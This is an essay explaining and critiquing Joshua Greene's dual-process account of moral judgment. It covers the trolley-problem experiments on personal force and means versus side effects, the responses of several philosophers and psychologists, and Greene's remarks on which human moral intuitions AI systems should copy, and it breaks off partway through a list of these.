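# Joshua Greene on which human moral intuitions AI should and should not copy

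## Which moral intuitions does Greene question, and what do the experiments show?

Joshua Greene is a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard who studies how people make moral judgments. He argues that some moral intuitions (judgments of right and wrong that come to mind without conscious reasoning) depend on features of an act that don't matter morally, such as whether the agent pushed the victim or pressed a switch. Anyone who wants an AI system to learn morality from people therefore has to decide whether it should learn these intuitions too.

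### The trolley cases and the camera

Greene's argument grew out of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can hit a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both cases trade one life for five, but most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of the push.

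Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends ultimately on its consequences alone, and it seems to favour the trade in both cases. (Psychologists usually write "utilitarian", after the best-known consequentialist theory.) Deontology is the view that rights and duties limit what people may do to bring about good consequences, and refusing to push is the typical deontological answer. In this research the labels describe people's answers, not the thinking behind them. Many deontologists, for example, give the "consequentialist" answer to the switch case.

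Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, separates the descriptive puzzle of why people approve of some of these trades and not others from the normative puzzle of when they ought to approve. Philosophers have long hoped that one set of principles would solve both, and would then help with real decisions in medicine, war and the design of machines such as self-driving cars. Greene thinks the descriptive answer may spoil this hope, because people's judgments may turn out to depend on features that few would defend on reflection.

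Greene explains moral judgment with a dual-process theory, in which it comes from both automatic emotional responses and controlled reasoning. In the footbridge case, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong negative response that usually outweighs the number of lives saved. The thought of hitting a switch sets off a weaker one. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. In Edge's *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, Greene describes the automatic settings as efficient and good enough most of the time, and manual mode as slow and easy to get wrong but able to deal with new kinds of problems. Greene therefore objects to using intuitions on problems they do not fit, but does not want people to discard them in general. Describing a lecture at St. John's College, Greene said that "we should think more like Mill and less like Kant" about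 peculiarly modern problems.

### What is wrong with pushing?

The footbridge case differs from the switch case in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) set out to separate two of these differences.

One difference between the footbridge and switch cases is personal force, which an agent uses when the force that hits the victim comes directly from the agent's own muscles. Pushing someone with the hands or a rigid pole counts. Firing a gun does not, because the force comes from an explosion, and neither does opening a trapdoor, because gravity makes the victim fall. The other difference is whether the victim is harmed as a means or as a side effect. The man on the footbridge is harmed as a means, because his body stops the trolley. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, since the plan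 would work just as well if the side track were empty. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, uses this second distinction to hold that harm intended as a means is harder to justify than equal harm that is only foreseen.

In one case, the bystander, whom the experimenters call Joe, presses a switch that opens a trapdoor and drops the man onto the track. Joe still uses the man as a means but applies no personal force. The table lists this case and the study's other trolley cases. Each participant read one case and rated how morally acceptable Joe's act was on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean more acceptable.

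| Case | What Joe does | Harm to the victim | Personal force | People | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard footbridge | Pushes the man off with his hands | Means | Yes | 154 | 3.89 |
| Footbridge pole | Pushes him off with a pole | Means | Yes | 72 | 4.15 |
| Footbridge switch | Stands beside him and opens a trapdoor with a switch | Means | No | 160 | 5.14 |
| Remote footbridge | Opens the trapdoor from a distance | Means | No | 82 | 5.02 |
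| Loop | Diverts the trolley onto a looping track, where the victim's body stops it | Means | No | 152 | 5.89 |
| Loop weight | The same, but a heavy weight behind the victim stops it | Side effect | No | 74 | 5.85 |
| Obstacle push | Pushes a man off a narrow footbridge to get to a switch | Means | Yes | 70 | 4.98 |
| Obstacle collide | Runs for the switch and knocks the man off on the way | Side effect | Yes | 70 | 6.25 |

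The first four rows show results from the first experiment, for which the researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and paid them $3 each. Distance made no significant difference, as people rated the trapdoor about the same whether Joe stood next to the victim or far away. Touch made no significant difference either, as people rated using the pole about the same as using the hands. Personal force did matter, with ratings about one point lower for the pole than for the adjacent switch, a small-to-moderate effect (0.40 standard deviations).

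Participants might have doubted that a man with a backpack could stop a real trolley, so the researchers asked them what they thought would really happen. Those who expected a worse outcome than the story described rated the act as less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. The effect also appeared in a different story, which 91 people read online. In this story, someone must lighten a speedboat to reach five drowning swimmers, and a passenger who cannot swim has to go overboard. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger with the hands, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger tumbled off the back.

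In all of these cases, harming the victim is a means. The second experiment (the last four rows) varied that as well, and the two factors interacted. The obstacle push, which combines personal force with harm as a means, scored lower than the other three cases, which did not differ significantly from one another. In one of those three, someone knocks a man to his death by running into him. People found this about as acceptable as diverting the trolley, even though it involves muscular force and bodily contact.

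One weakness of this design is that Joe does not use the man's body in the obstacle push case, and only needs him out of the way. Greene and colleagues counted the harm as a means because the plan requires the push, which is a separate, harmful movement, but they conceded that the fall itself is not strictly necessary. Their reanalysis of 19 dilemmas from earlier work by Cushman and others supports the result. They found the same interaction there, and personal force again mattered only where the harm was a means. But in that set, harm as a means also lowered ratings without any personal force, though by less. So the evidence that personal force matters only with intention is stronger than the evidence that intention matters only with personal force.

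Greene later called the two-factor account "only an approximation", and some ratings in the table don't fit it. The loop case and the two trapdoor cases all involve harm as a means without personal force, yet people rated the loop case higher. The obstacle push is coded the same way as the standard footbridge case but scored about a point better. Greene also notes that people recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is much more like hitting a switch than like pushing. To explain such cases, Greene uses a theory about how people learn to feel that certain kinds of action are bad.

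### The same experiments in 45 countries

The 2009 participants were mostly passers-by in two American cities, so their answers are weak evidence about human intuition in general. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters (*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, 2022).

Personal force lowered acceptability ratings in all three clusters. In the trolley story, ratings on the nine-point scale fell by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern, and the speedboat story showed the same pattern. The interaction between personal force and intention was less uniform. The team tested it with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, and had set 10 as the threshold for strong evidence. The Western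 cluster easily passed 10 in both stories. In the trolley story, the Southern cluster fell just short at 9.4, and the Eastern cluster reached only 0.6. Neither cluster came near 10 in the speedboat story.

These last results are inconclusive and do not show that the interaction is absent. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 usable participants per cluster in this part of the study but had only 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern, because strict exclusions, registered in advance, removed 80.6% of the whole sample from the main analysis. Just over half of all participants already knew dilemmas of this kind, and others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing. When the researchers included the people who knew the dilemmas, evidence for the interaction in the Southern cluster became very strong for the trolley story. With no exclusions at all, the Eastern cluster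 also met the threshold for evidence for that story.

They also compared the ordinary switch case with the trapdoor operated by a nearby switch, and found strong evidence in every cluster that using harm as a means lowers ratings even when nobody pushes anyone. The comparison does not fully isolate that effect, because the trapdoor also drops a man from a height, and Greene and colleagues had already suspected that the drop itself makes the act seem worse.

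"Universal" also needs qualifying, because the participants were mostly young, educated people with internet access, and the team did not try to reach small-scale societies such as hunter-gatherers. Still, the effect of personal force on trolley judgments is now about as well established as any finding in this literature.

### Are deontological judgments automatic?

Greene uses the Central Tension Principle, from *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), to explain what kind of thinking makes pushing sway people. According to this principle, automatic emotional responses preferentially support characteristically deontological judgments, while conscious reasoning and cognitive control preferentially support characteristically consequentialist ones. Much of the later argument depends on this principle.

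Several kinds of evidence favour Greene's dual-process theory. In brain-imaging studies that Greene and others published in 2001 and 2004, consequentialist answers came with more activity in regions linked to reasoning and control, and deontological answers with more activity in regions linked to emotion. Patients with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in emotion are more likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. When people had to perform a second mental task at the same time, their consequentialist judgments slowed down but their deontological ones did not.

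The evidence is less clear than it first appeared. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that critics had "convincingly overturned" the original reading of the early reaction-time data, but maintained that other research supported the theory. Some "reasoning" brain regions were also active during the footbridge case, and some "emotional" ones during the switch case. In the three experiments in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people who gave deontological answers were less confident when the consequences favored the opposite answer, and a demanding second task did not remove this effect. This suggests that the pull of saving more lives is partly intuitive too.

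Dale and Gawronski (2022) offer a more systematic challenge in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. They start from a flaw in the trolley cases, which is that the consequentialist answer is always to act and the deontological answer is always to do nothing. Suppose one person approves of pulling the lever only when it saves five, and another would approve even if it saved just one. Both count as consequentialists in the trolley problem, even though the second person ignores the numbers.

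The CNI model, which Gawronski developed with others, deals with this by using four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm either forbids the act or requires it, and the benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the costs. From the pattern of answers the researchers estimate three quantities between 0 and 1: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction over action (I). For the trolley-like version, where a norm forbids the act but the benefits are greater, the model gives

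probability of choosing to act = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I).

One can read this as a sequence. The person acts if the consequences decide the matter, or if neither the consequences nor the norm decides it and the person has a general readiness to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I, the general preference for inaction, is 0.6. The probability of acting is then about 47%. If I rises to 0.8, the probability falls to about 38%, even though the person cares just as much about consequences and norms as before. In an ordinary trolley study, that drop would look like a shift towards deontology.

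This matters because the Central Tension Principle makes predictions about C and N. If consequentialist judgments need controlled reasoning, a distracting task should lower C. In two experiments that Dale and Gawronski cite, the task did not change C but raised I, meaning that people became more reluctant to act. If deontological judgments come from emotion, making the dilemma more personal should raise N. In two further experiments, doing so lowered N and raised I.

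Dale and Gawronski reject the possible defense of Greene that reluctance to act *is* the deontological response, a gut-level "do no harm." Putting people in a happy mood, which should soften a negative gut response, lowered their sensitivity to norms (N) but left their reluctance to act (I) unchanged. A defender would therefore have to tie emotion to I for one set of results and to N for another. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes a more recent experiment in which thinking about the reasons for a choice increased sensitivity to norms but did not change sensitivity to consequences. A simple dual-process theory would predict the opposite.

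Baron and Goodwin, in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the CNI model depends on a substantial number of "perverse" answers, in which people reject an option that both the norm and the consequences favour. Such answers may only show that participants read an ambiguous story differently from the experimenters. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, defend the model against an earlier round of these criticisms. The experiments that made dilemmas "more personal" are also limited as evidence against Greene, because they changed the question from whether the act is acceptable to whether the participant would do it. None of them compared a push with a switch, so they are evidence against his account of the mental processes but not against the 2009 finding about pushing.

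Dale and Gawronski accept a modest version of Greene's argument. It holds that personal force strongly influences people's judgments about trolley cases but is morally irrelevant, so those judgments are at least somewhat unreliable. The first premise rests on the rating experiments and does not depend on a theory of the brain. To support the second, Greene imagines a friend who phones from the tracks for moral advice. Hardly anyone would reply that it depends on whether the friend would have to push the man or could use a switch.

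But this argument does not show which judgment is mistaken. People may be too sensitive to force when they condemn the push, or not sensitive enough to the killing when they approve of the switch. Greene raises both possibilities, and the experiments cannot show which is correct. He decides between them using the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, which is about when automatic settings deserve trust.

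## Why does Greene distrust intuitions about unfamiliar problems, and do the objections succeed?

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene describes two ways psychology can inform ethics. The "direct route" is to check whether people base a particular judgment on something that should not matter. The "indirect route" is to check whether the kind of thinking behind a judgment suits the problem. Greene needs the indirect route because the direct one does not settle whether people are wrong about the push or about the switch.

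### The direct route

Greene's simplest example concerns juries in death-penalty cases. Research shows that the defendant's race affects their decisions, and it ought not to, so these juries make at least some bad decisions. This conclusion requires both the research and the moral premise. Greene grants that a sceptic might say the example merely applies values people already hold, so he adds a case in which science is supposed to challenge the values themselves.

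Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, met later and fell in love. They take precautions against having children with genetic diseases, but many people still feel that their relationship is wrong. Suppose this feeling evolved because incest tended to produce children with such diseases. That danger is not a special issue for Joe and Jane, so Greene concludes that people with no other reason to condemn the couple should not do so.

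Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, objects that the evolutionary explanation adds nothing. If someone can say what is bad about all incest, for instance that it erodes important social boundaries, the origin of the feeling does not refute that reason. If nobody can, people should probably stop condemning the couple, wherever the feeling came from. Greene anticipated something like this in a footnote, where he says that the words "no additional reason" only keep people from falling back on other reasons, so that they have to consider the feeling in light of the evidence about its origin.

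Greene has the stronger argument here if intuitions carry any weight of their own. People may reasonably treat a strong and widely shared feeling that an act is wrong as some evidence that it is wrong, much as they trust their eyesight without a theory of optics. That evidence can then be lost if the feeling is explained by something unrelated to the case at hand. Lott also accepts that, other things being equal, a principle gains some support from fitting our intuitions, which would make little sense if intuitions carried no weight.

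Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, had raised a related objection to Greene's earlier work. Greene's trolley argument holds that deontological intuitions deserve no trust because they respond to how "personal" a harm is, which is morally irrelevant. Berker points out that the premise about moral irrelevance comes from armchair reflection. The argument would also be just as plausible without the word "emotional", or if a single mental faculty produced both deontological and consequentialist judgments, so it does not depend on the brain scans.

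In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he circulated as a work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that no moral conclusion follows from science alone, but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. It took an experiment to find out that people are about twice as likely to approve of the trapdoor switch as of the push, and nearly everyone shares the moral premise that makes this finding matter. Greene also concedes that his argument doesn't depend on neuroscience, since brain data are only one kind of evidence for a psychological theory. Berker is therefore right about the brain scans, but his objection doesn't defeat Greene's use of the behavioural experiments.

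Greene and Berker still disagree about which judgments to blame. Greene argues that consequentialist reasoning about trolleys depends only on the number of deaths, which is the same with a pole as with a switch. He concludes that the intuitive response must be what makes people judge the two cases differently. Berker doubts that this shows counting deaths is the right way to judge. A deontologist can say that counting ignores things that matter, such as the separateness of persons (roughly, the idea that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another). In his 2010 notes, Greene admits that deontological thinking may be right in general and only "imperfectly implemented in our intuitions." He therefore needs a broader reason to distrust these intuitions.

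### The indirect route

The broader argument has three premises:

1. The Central Tension Principle: deontological judgments lean on automatic responses, and consequentialist ones on controlled reasoning.
2. The No Cognitive Miracles Principle: on unfamiliar problems, people ought to rely less on automatic settings and more on manual mode.
3. Trolley dilemmas, along with many of the moral problems that now divide people, are unfamiliar.

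Greene concludes that on such problems people should give less weight to deontological intuitions and lean towards approaches that aim only at good consequences. He says the effect can "nudge us, if not propel us" towards new conclusions. One of the argument's premises, the Central Tension Principle, has the empirical problems already described, so the argument has them too. The other two premises face separate objections.

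The No Cognitive Miracles Principle rests on the claim that automatic responses need past trial and error to work well, because they are too fast to work out each situation anew. Greene knows of only three ways that trial and error can shape them. Genes can carry our ancestors' experience, as with a predisposition to fear snakes. Culture can carry other people's experience, as when someone who has never been harmed by a gun is afraid of guns. And people learn from their own mistakes, as when a child touches a hot stove. A problem is unfamiliar if we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" with it, and Greene writes that reliably good instincts about such problems would be "a cognitive miracle".

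Hearing about a problem does not make it familiar in Greene's sense. Everyone has heard about global warming, but Greene points out that nobody has trial-and-error experience of solving it, because humanity is still on its first trial.

Greene offers two signs that a problem may be unfamiliar. One is that it arises from recent cultural developments, as climate change, global terrorism and many questions in bioethics do. The other is that people disagree about what to do even though they seem to agree on the nonmoral facts. In that case their intuitions probably conflict, and at least one side's intuitions must be misleading it. Greene thinks the switch and footbridge cases show one or both signs.

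Greene's favourite example is poverty. People feel obliged to save a child drowning in front of them, but much less obliged to save a distant stranger, even when they could easily do so. One of Greene's undergraduate students found that distance alone affects people's judgments about whether they have to help. Evolution did not prepare people for a world where they could help someone so far away, so on Greene's account their weak feeling about the stranger is no guide to what they owe.

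### Is reasoning any more reliable?

Greene says that the No Cognitive Miracles Principle offers guidance "while presupposing nothing about what is morally good or bad." This would answer another of Berker's objections, that nobody can dismiss emotional responses as sloppy shortcuts to the moral truth without first knowing what that truth is. Greene replies that a response that hasn't been shaped by experience with a problem is unlikely to do well by any standard.

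That defends only half of the principle. The other half recommends reasoning, but a lack of experience does not make reasoning reliable. Berker cites researchers who find that outside ethics, fast and simple methods often beat slow deliberation. Sackris and Dale argue that even if dual-process theory is true, people seeking moral knowledge have no clear grounds for preferring one system to the other.

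Reasoning also has to start from some view of what to aim at. A learner driver wants to arrive without hitting anyone and can reason about how to do that. In the footbridge case, people disagree about the aim itself. Greene can point out that practically everyone, including deontologists, thinks better consequences are preferable when all else is equal. But deontologists think all else is not equal when someone has to push a man to his death. Reasoning only from the shared premise leaves out what they care about.

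Another problem is that experience can make an intuition useful without making it morally reliable. A child who gets burned learns that touching the stove was a mistake. But natural selection favors responses that aid survival and reproduction, and an intuition can do that and still be morally bad. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, notes that the link between practical and moral reliability "hangs over Greene's entire argument". Greene's principle therefore gives much more reason to distrust some intuitions than to trust the others.

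The principle also predicts, oddly, that people with psychopathy, or with damage to a brain region involved in emotion, will sometimes make better decisions than healthy people. Greene accepts this. Berker thought such patients were a problem for Greene, because many of them make disastrous decisions in their own lives. But the principle predicts an advantage only on unfamiliar problems. A person without working automatic settings should do badly at everyday problems, so these disasters are not evidence against it.

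### Can anyone tell which problems are unfamiliar?

Dale mainly objects to the third premise, and in particular to its notion of unfamiliarity. Greene treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, yet a new driver already has good hand-eye coordination, can judge distances and has spent years riding in cars. Even the most routine decision is partly new, because circumstances never repeat exactly. Every problem is partly familiar, and Greene does not say how much experience is enough. Dale doubts that brain activity could provide a threshold, since the regions involved do not divide neatly into emotional and reasoning ones. In Greene's own research, one of them, the inferior parietal lobe, appears in both groups.

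Experience varies between people as well. The daughter of climate scientists may have grown up thinking about climate change, while a friend has hardly considered it. If everyone has to judge their own familiarity with each problem, they will need self-knowledge that people generally lack. Dale also tries a definition based on Greene's book *Moral Tribes* (2013), on which problems of selfishness within a group are familiar and conflicts between groups are not. This fits many of Greene's examples, but cultures have their own established views about how to treat other groups, so familiarity still varies. Dale concludes that the concept should be abandoned.

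This conclusion is too strong. The principle tells people to rely *less* on one kind of thinking and *more* on another, so it can work even if familiarity comes in degrees. And Dale counts having thought about a problem as a kind of familiarity with it, whereas Greene requires trial and error. The climate scientists' daughter knows more than her friend, but she has not tried out solutions to climate change and seen the results.

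The difficulty of separating familiar from unfamiliar problems is a more serious objection in the trolley cases. Greene elsewhere calls personal violence an "age-old" problem, and Dale reasonably assumes that it counts as familiar. Pushing a man to his death is personal violence, but practically nobody has experience of doing it to stop a trolley, so whether the footbridge case is familiar depends on how one describes it. Greene could say that the aversion to pushing people developed where pushing them rarely saved anyone, so it is insensitive to the five lives the push would save. A deontologist could say that the aversion protects people from others who think they have a good reason to kill them, as it does in the footbridge case.

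Disagreement does not settle the matter. Dale observes that people also disagree about familiar problems. Disagreement can also show that someone's intuitions are wrong without showing whose.

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, who discusses Greene's argument in a lecture course on moral psychology, gives a more precise version of this worry. By definition, a problem is unfamiliar only if our experience of it is *inadequate*. We can't tell whether our experience is adequate unless we know how the automatic processes work and what they need. Without that knowledge, we can't identify unfamiliar problems, and the principle is of no practical use. Butterfill compares moral intuition with people's quick predictions about how objects will move. These predictions seem to follow a mistaken theory of physics, yet they are correct in some very unusual situations, such as watching cartoons. Newness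 alone is therefore a poor sign that an intuitive response will fail.

Greene can answer that he claims only that his two signs support educated guesses. But if "inadequate" experience is defined as experience that leaves a response unreliable, the No Cognitive Miracles Principle amounts to advice not to rely on unreliable responses, which nobody would dispute. The hard part is then to show that the intuition against pushing is unreliable, and the principle doesn't help with that.

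A more modest version of the argument may survive this. *Greene contra Ethics*, a section of Butterfill's course, reconstructs part of the argument as the claim that philosophers should not use judgments about particular scenarios as premises unless they can infer those judgments from something else. Uncertainty may be enough to support this rule. If nobody can tell whether experience has prepared us for the footbridge case, a bare intuition about it is a weak foundation for a theory. But consequentialists and deontologists could both accept the rule, so it does not favour either of them.

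### Is double effect only a summary of intuitions?

Deontological philosophers reason carefully and at length, which seems to count against attributing their views to automatic settings. Greene replies that their reasoning mostly organises intuitions they already have. His main example is the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm caused as a means from harm caused as a side effect. People all over the world make judgments that fit this doctrine without having heard of it. Greene infers that philosophers arrived at the doctrine by summarising such judgments. If so, the doctrine rests on these judgments and cannot justify them.

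He also cites an experiment, which Lott describes, on the order in which people read dilemmas. Philosophers and non-philosophers judged cases resembling the switch and footbridge dilemmas, and in both groups the judgments depended on which kind came first. Greene takes this as a sign that both groups were trying to be consistent. But only the philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect if they had seen a switch-like case first. He concludes that they adjusted their principles to fit the judgments they had just made. This is good evidence that intuitions about cases influence which principles philosophers accept, but much weaker evidence that the principles have no other support.

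Lott's objection to the indirect route has the same form as the one about incest. Either double effect has a justification beyond its fit with intuitions or it does not. If it has none, people should be suspicious of it whether or not dual-process theory is true. If it has one, the theory does not undermine it. Lott gives two candidates:

- Warren Quinn argues that someone who harms a person as a means treats that person as material for his own plans. This violates an ideal of people as free and equal, in which nobody has to serve purposes that he or she cannot share.
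- Ralph Wedgwood argues that the reasons against an act depend partly on how closely the agent is involved in its bad effects, and that agents are more closely involved in what they intend than in what they merely foresee.

Lott claims only that neither argument restates intuitions about cases, not that either succeeds, and he complains that Greene never discusses arguments of this sort. A defender of Greene could reply that automatic settings make ideals like Quinn's attractive, but Lott answers that nothing in the data shows this. The loop case, in which the victim's body stops a diverted trolley, gives Lott some support. Quinn's argument seems to imply that diverting the trolley is worse there than in the version where a weight stops it, but people in Greene's experiment rated the two almost the same. A philosopher who followed Quinn would therefore have to go against the common intuition,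 which a summary of intuitions would never require.

Still, Lott's dilemma does not make psychology irrelevant. A philosopher may accept double effect partly because of Quinn's argument and partly because the doctrine fits many judgments about cases. Evidence that those judgments are unreliable would weaken the support they provide, even if it did not affect Quinn's argument.

The dispute matters because deontologists regard the two factors in the footbridge case, personal force and whether the harm is a means or a side effect, differently. In an early version of the argument, Greene compared the deontologist to Alice, who says she chooses partners for their wit and kindness but in fact approves of everyone over six foot four and no one else. The comparison works well enough for personal force. Hardly any deontologist would say that pushing is worse than using a switch because it takes muscle,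 and Berker writes that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters whether one harms someone with bare hands or from a distance. But many deontologists openly say that it matters whether a victim's harm is a means or a side effect. Unlike Alice, they name the factor that affects their judgment and defend it, so Greene cannot treat it as irrelevant without assuming what he has to prove.

The case against this second intuition therefore needs a further argument. In his 2010 notes, Greene mentions that the tendency to distinguish means from side effects may be a by-product of how our emotional alarm system represents actions. Even so, a by-product can still track something that matters. Berker observes that evolution also gave people, directly or indirectly, the capacity for consequentialist thinking and mathematics, and Greene agrees that a judgment isn't wrong just because it arose as a by-product.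 He would also have to argue that the problem is unfamiliar, that reasoning handles it better, and that arguments like Quinn's and Wedgwood's fail. Greene hopes that science will eventually trace every departure from consequentialism to some factor that everyone regards as irrelevant. He has found one such factor, personal force, but the distinction between means and side effects does not yet qualify as another.

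## What does Greene say machines should take from human morality?

Greene argues that whether an intuition deserves trust depends on the experience that shaped it. Greene (2017) makes this more precise in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* by borrowing two kinds of learning from computer science. The paper is about human intuition, but AI researchers use the same two kinds of learning, so it is the closest Greene has come to a theory of what a machine would learn from human moral judgments. His remarks about AI itself, in talks, interviews and one short conference paper, are less definite.

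### The rat that keeps pressing

Model-free learning attaches value directly to actions, based on past rewards. A rat that once found cheese after turning right out of a red room will feel an urge to turn right there again, without knowing that cheese lies in the next room. Reaching the red room then becomes rewarding in itself, so the rat can learn the turn that leads there, and eventually a whole route. Model-based learning builds a causal picture of the world, such as a map of the maze, and values actions by their predicted results.

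Acting on habit takes little computation, whereas a model-based learner has to store a map and search through possible routes, and it can make a mistake at every extra step. But it adapts quickly. If someone moves the cheese, it only has to update the map, while a model-free learner may have to start again with habits that now lead it to the wrong place.

Greene illustrates the weakness of habits with an experiment that the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They take it out, feed it until it is full, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, because the value has become attached to the pressing rather than the food. Greene's title is a joke about how a philosophical rat might explain its pressing as a duty. In 2013 Cushman and another psychologist, Molly Crockett, independently proposed that automatic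 moral responses work this way and that moral reasoning is model-based. Greene adopts their proposal.

Greene says a reliable intuition needs good data and a good trainer. Good data are cases representative of those in which the learner will use the intuition. For example, someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not at ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer, which need not be a person, provides feedback that matches the values of whoever judges the result.

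Planning does not make up for bad training. If a rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot taste, the rat will die whether it acts from habit or plans with an internal model, unless that model includes the poison. Greene thinks no model-free system, however sophisticated, can overcome unrepresentative data or a trainer with the wrong values.

### The footbridge case in numbers

Greene thinks people recoil from pushing someone off a footbridge because they have learned, from their own experience and other people's, that violence hurts its victims and brings punishment. In the footbridge case, the push is still violent, but it is assumed to have the best possible result.

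Suppose a model-free learner has seen 1,000 pushes. In 990 of them one person died, and in the other 10 nobody did. The learner values an act by the average number of lives gained or lost:

value of pushing = (990 × (−1) + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = −0.99.

On the footbridge, pushing saves a net four lives. The learner still does not push, because it compares its value for pushing, −0.99, with its value for doing nothing, 0, and this comparison leaves out the five people on the track. A planner that accepts the stipulated facts predicts a net gain of four lives and pushes.

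More experience would not simply fix the learner. If someone made it push in footbridge cases, each worth +4, its average value for pushing would turn positive after 248 cases. But if it did not distinguish footbridges from other places, it would then favour pushing people everywhere.

The planner has a weakness too, because in real life nobody stipulates the facts. Let *p* be the chance that the man's body stops the trolley. The expected net gain from pushing him is 5*p* − 1 lives, so pushing saves lives on average only if *p* is above 20%. A planner that badly overestimates *p* will kill people needlessly, which an inflexible habit of not pushing would have prevented. This is compatible with Greene's argument that the habit is a bad guide when success is certain. He describes himself as a fan of trolley dilemmas "as scientific tools, not as normative guides."

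### Railton's defence of learned intuitions

The philosopher Peter Railton has a higher opinion of intuition than Greene does. In the 2014 article that Greene is answering, Railton describes a defence lawyer who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of dealing with people, so it was neither innate nor crude. Railton cites research showing that humans and other mammals have learning systems that combine a lot of evidence in this way.

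Greene accepts nearly all of this but disputes the emphasis. An intuition can form flexibly over a lifetime and still be inflexible when someone uses it. People can override their horror at pushing the man, but they can't make it go away. The lawyer also had plenty of relevant experience, but she had learned from it how to persuade a jury, which is not the same as being right. Greene imagines a prosecutor with even better instincts, who plays on the jurors' prejudices and wins a conviction against an innocent man.

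The two also discuss a case by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex once, using contraception. Railton defends the common feeling that they are being reckless with their relationship, and Greene grants that evolution and culture may have supplied good data about that risk. In 2014 Greene had dismissed a similar feeling about Joe and Jane, where the supposed danger was genetic disease. The same feeling can therefore be reliable in one case and unreliable in another, so knowing the subject of an intuition isn't enough to tell whether it is a good one.

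Railton later used new trolley cases to argue that intuitions draw on a causal model of the whole situation. Most people approved of using muscular force to shove a man onto a suicide bomber to save the passengers on a bus, but disapproved of beckoning a man into a trolley's path, which takes no force. However, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, found a confound that probably influenced Railton's results. In their own study, with larger and more diverse samples, people's judgments depended both on personal force and on whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

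Greene's learning account does not easily explain why people would judge harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. If people value actions through habits and outcomes through models, they should judge two cases with the same action and the same outcome alike. McHugh and colleagues object that people judge the loop case, in which the victim's body stops the trolley, differently from the ordinary switch case. In both, someone moves a switch and one person dies instead of five. The evidence for such differences is mixed. Greene's own loop cases showed almost no difference, and a 2017 meta-analysis found only a small effect overall.

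Greene suggests in a footnote that model-free learning may fail to register side effects in general, so that a habit responds to harm that is part of the plan but not to other harm. But telling the two apart requires some representation of the plan, including the fact that the man's body stops the trolley, and that representation is already a causal model. In another footnote, Greene concedes that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models, as our sense of grammar perhaps does, but he replies that people cannot adjust those on the spot either. That seems right, but then his argument depends much more on intuitions being inflexible than on their being model-free.

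### "Me vs. Us" and "Us vs. Them"

Greene divides moral problems according to who is in conflict. "Me vs. Us" problems set one person's interest against the group's. His standard example is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture, but together they leave too little grass for any of them. Guilt, gratitude and anger help people cooperate in such situations, and so do the norms children learn first, such as those against hitting, stealing, lying and breaking promises. People get a lifetime of practice at these problems, so Greene thinks their intuitions about them are fairly good.

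"Us vs. Them" problems arise between groups that have different interests or different ideas about how to live together. The main trouble is bad training. People who learn from their own group's approval tend to pick up its views on issues like abortion or climate change, because disagreeing with the group is not very rewarding. Greene writes that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. Strictly, that holds only if the two sides are equally large, but he only needs many of them to be wrong.

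The division is rough, and people sometimes learn to overcome group bias. Railton's example is the quick change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage, which he attributes largely to people's sympathy for gay relatives, friends and colleagues. Greene agrees but suspects that the case is unusual, because gay people are often born into families that are hostile to them, so the conflict was partly within the group.

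### The bugs Greene listed for AI researchers

In early 2015 Greene gave a talk at an AI conference in Puerto Rico. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had suggested that he come, as Greene explains in Applied Sentience's *Moral Tribes to Moral Lives*. In the slides for the talk, Greene, in *Human Morality Features and Bugs*, asks what moral thinking people should put into AI and what moral thinking they should use to govern it. The features are the mechanisms that make cooperation possible. The slides present these tendencies as bugs:

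- **Group bias.** Moral common sense differs between groups, which leads to conflicts of the "Us vs. Them" kind.
- **Distance.** When the person in need was nearby, 68% thought they had to help, against 34% when the person was far away.
- **Numbers.** The value that people place on saving lives seems to rise more and more slowly as the number of lives grows. Greene puts a question mark after this one.
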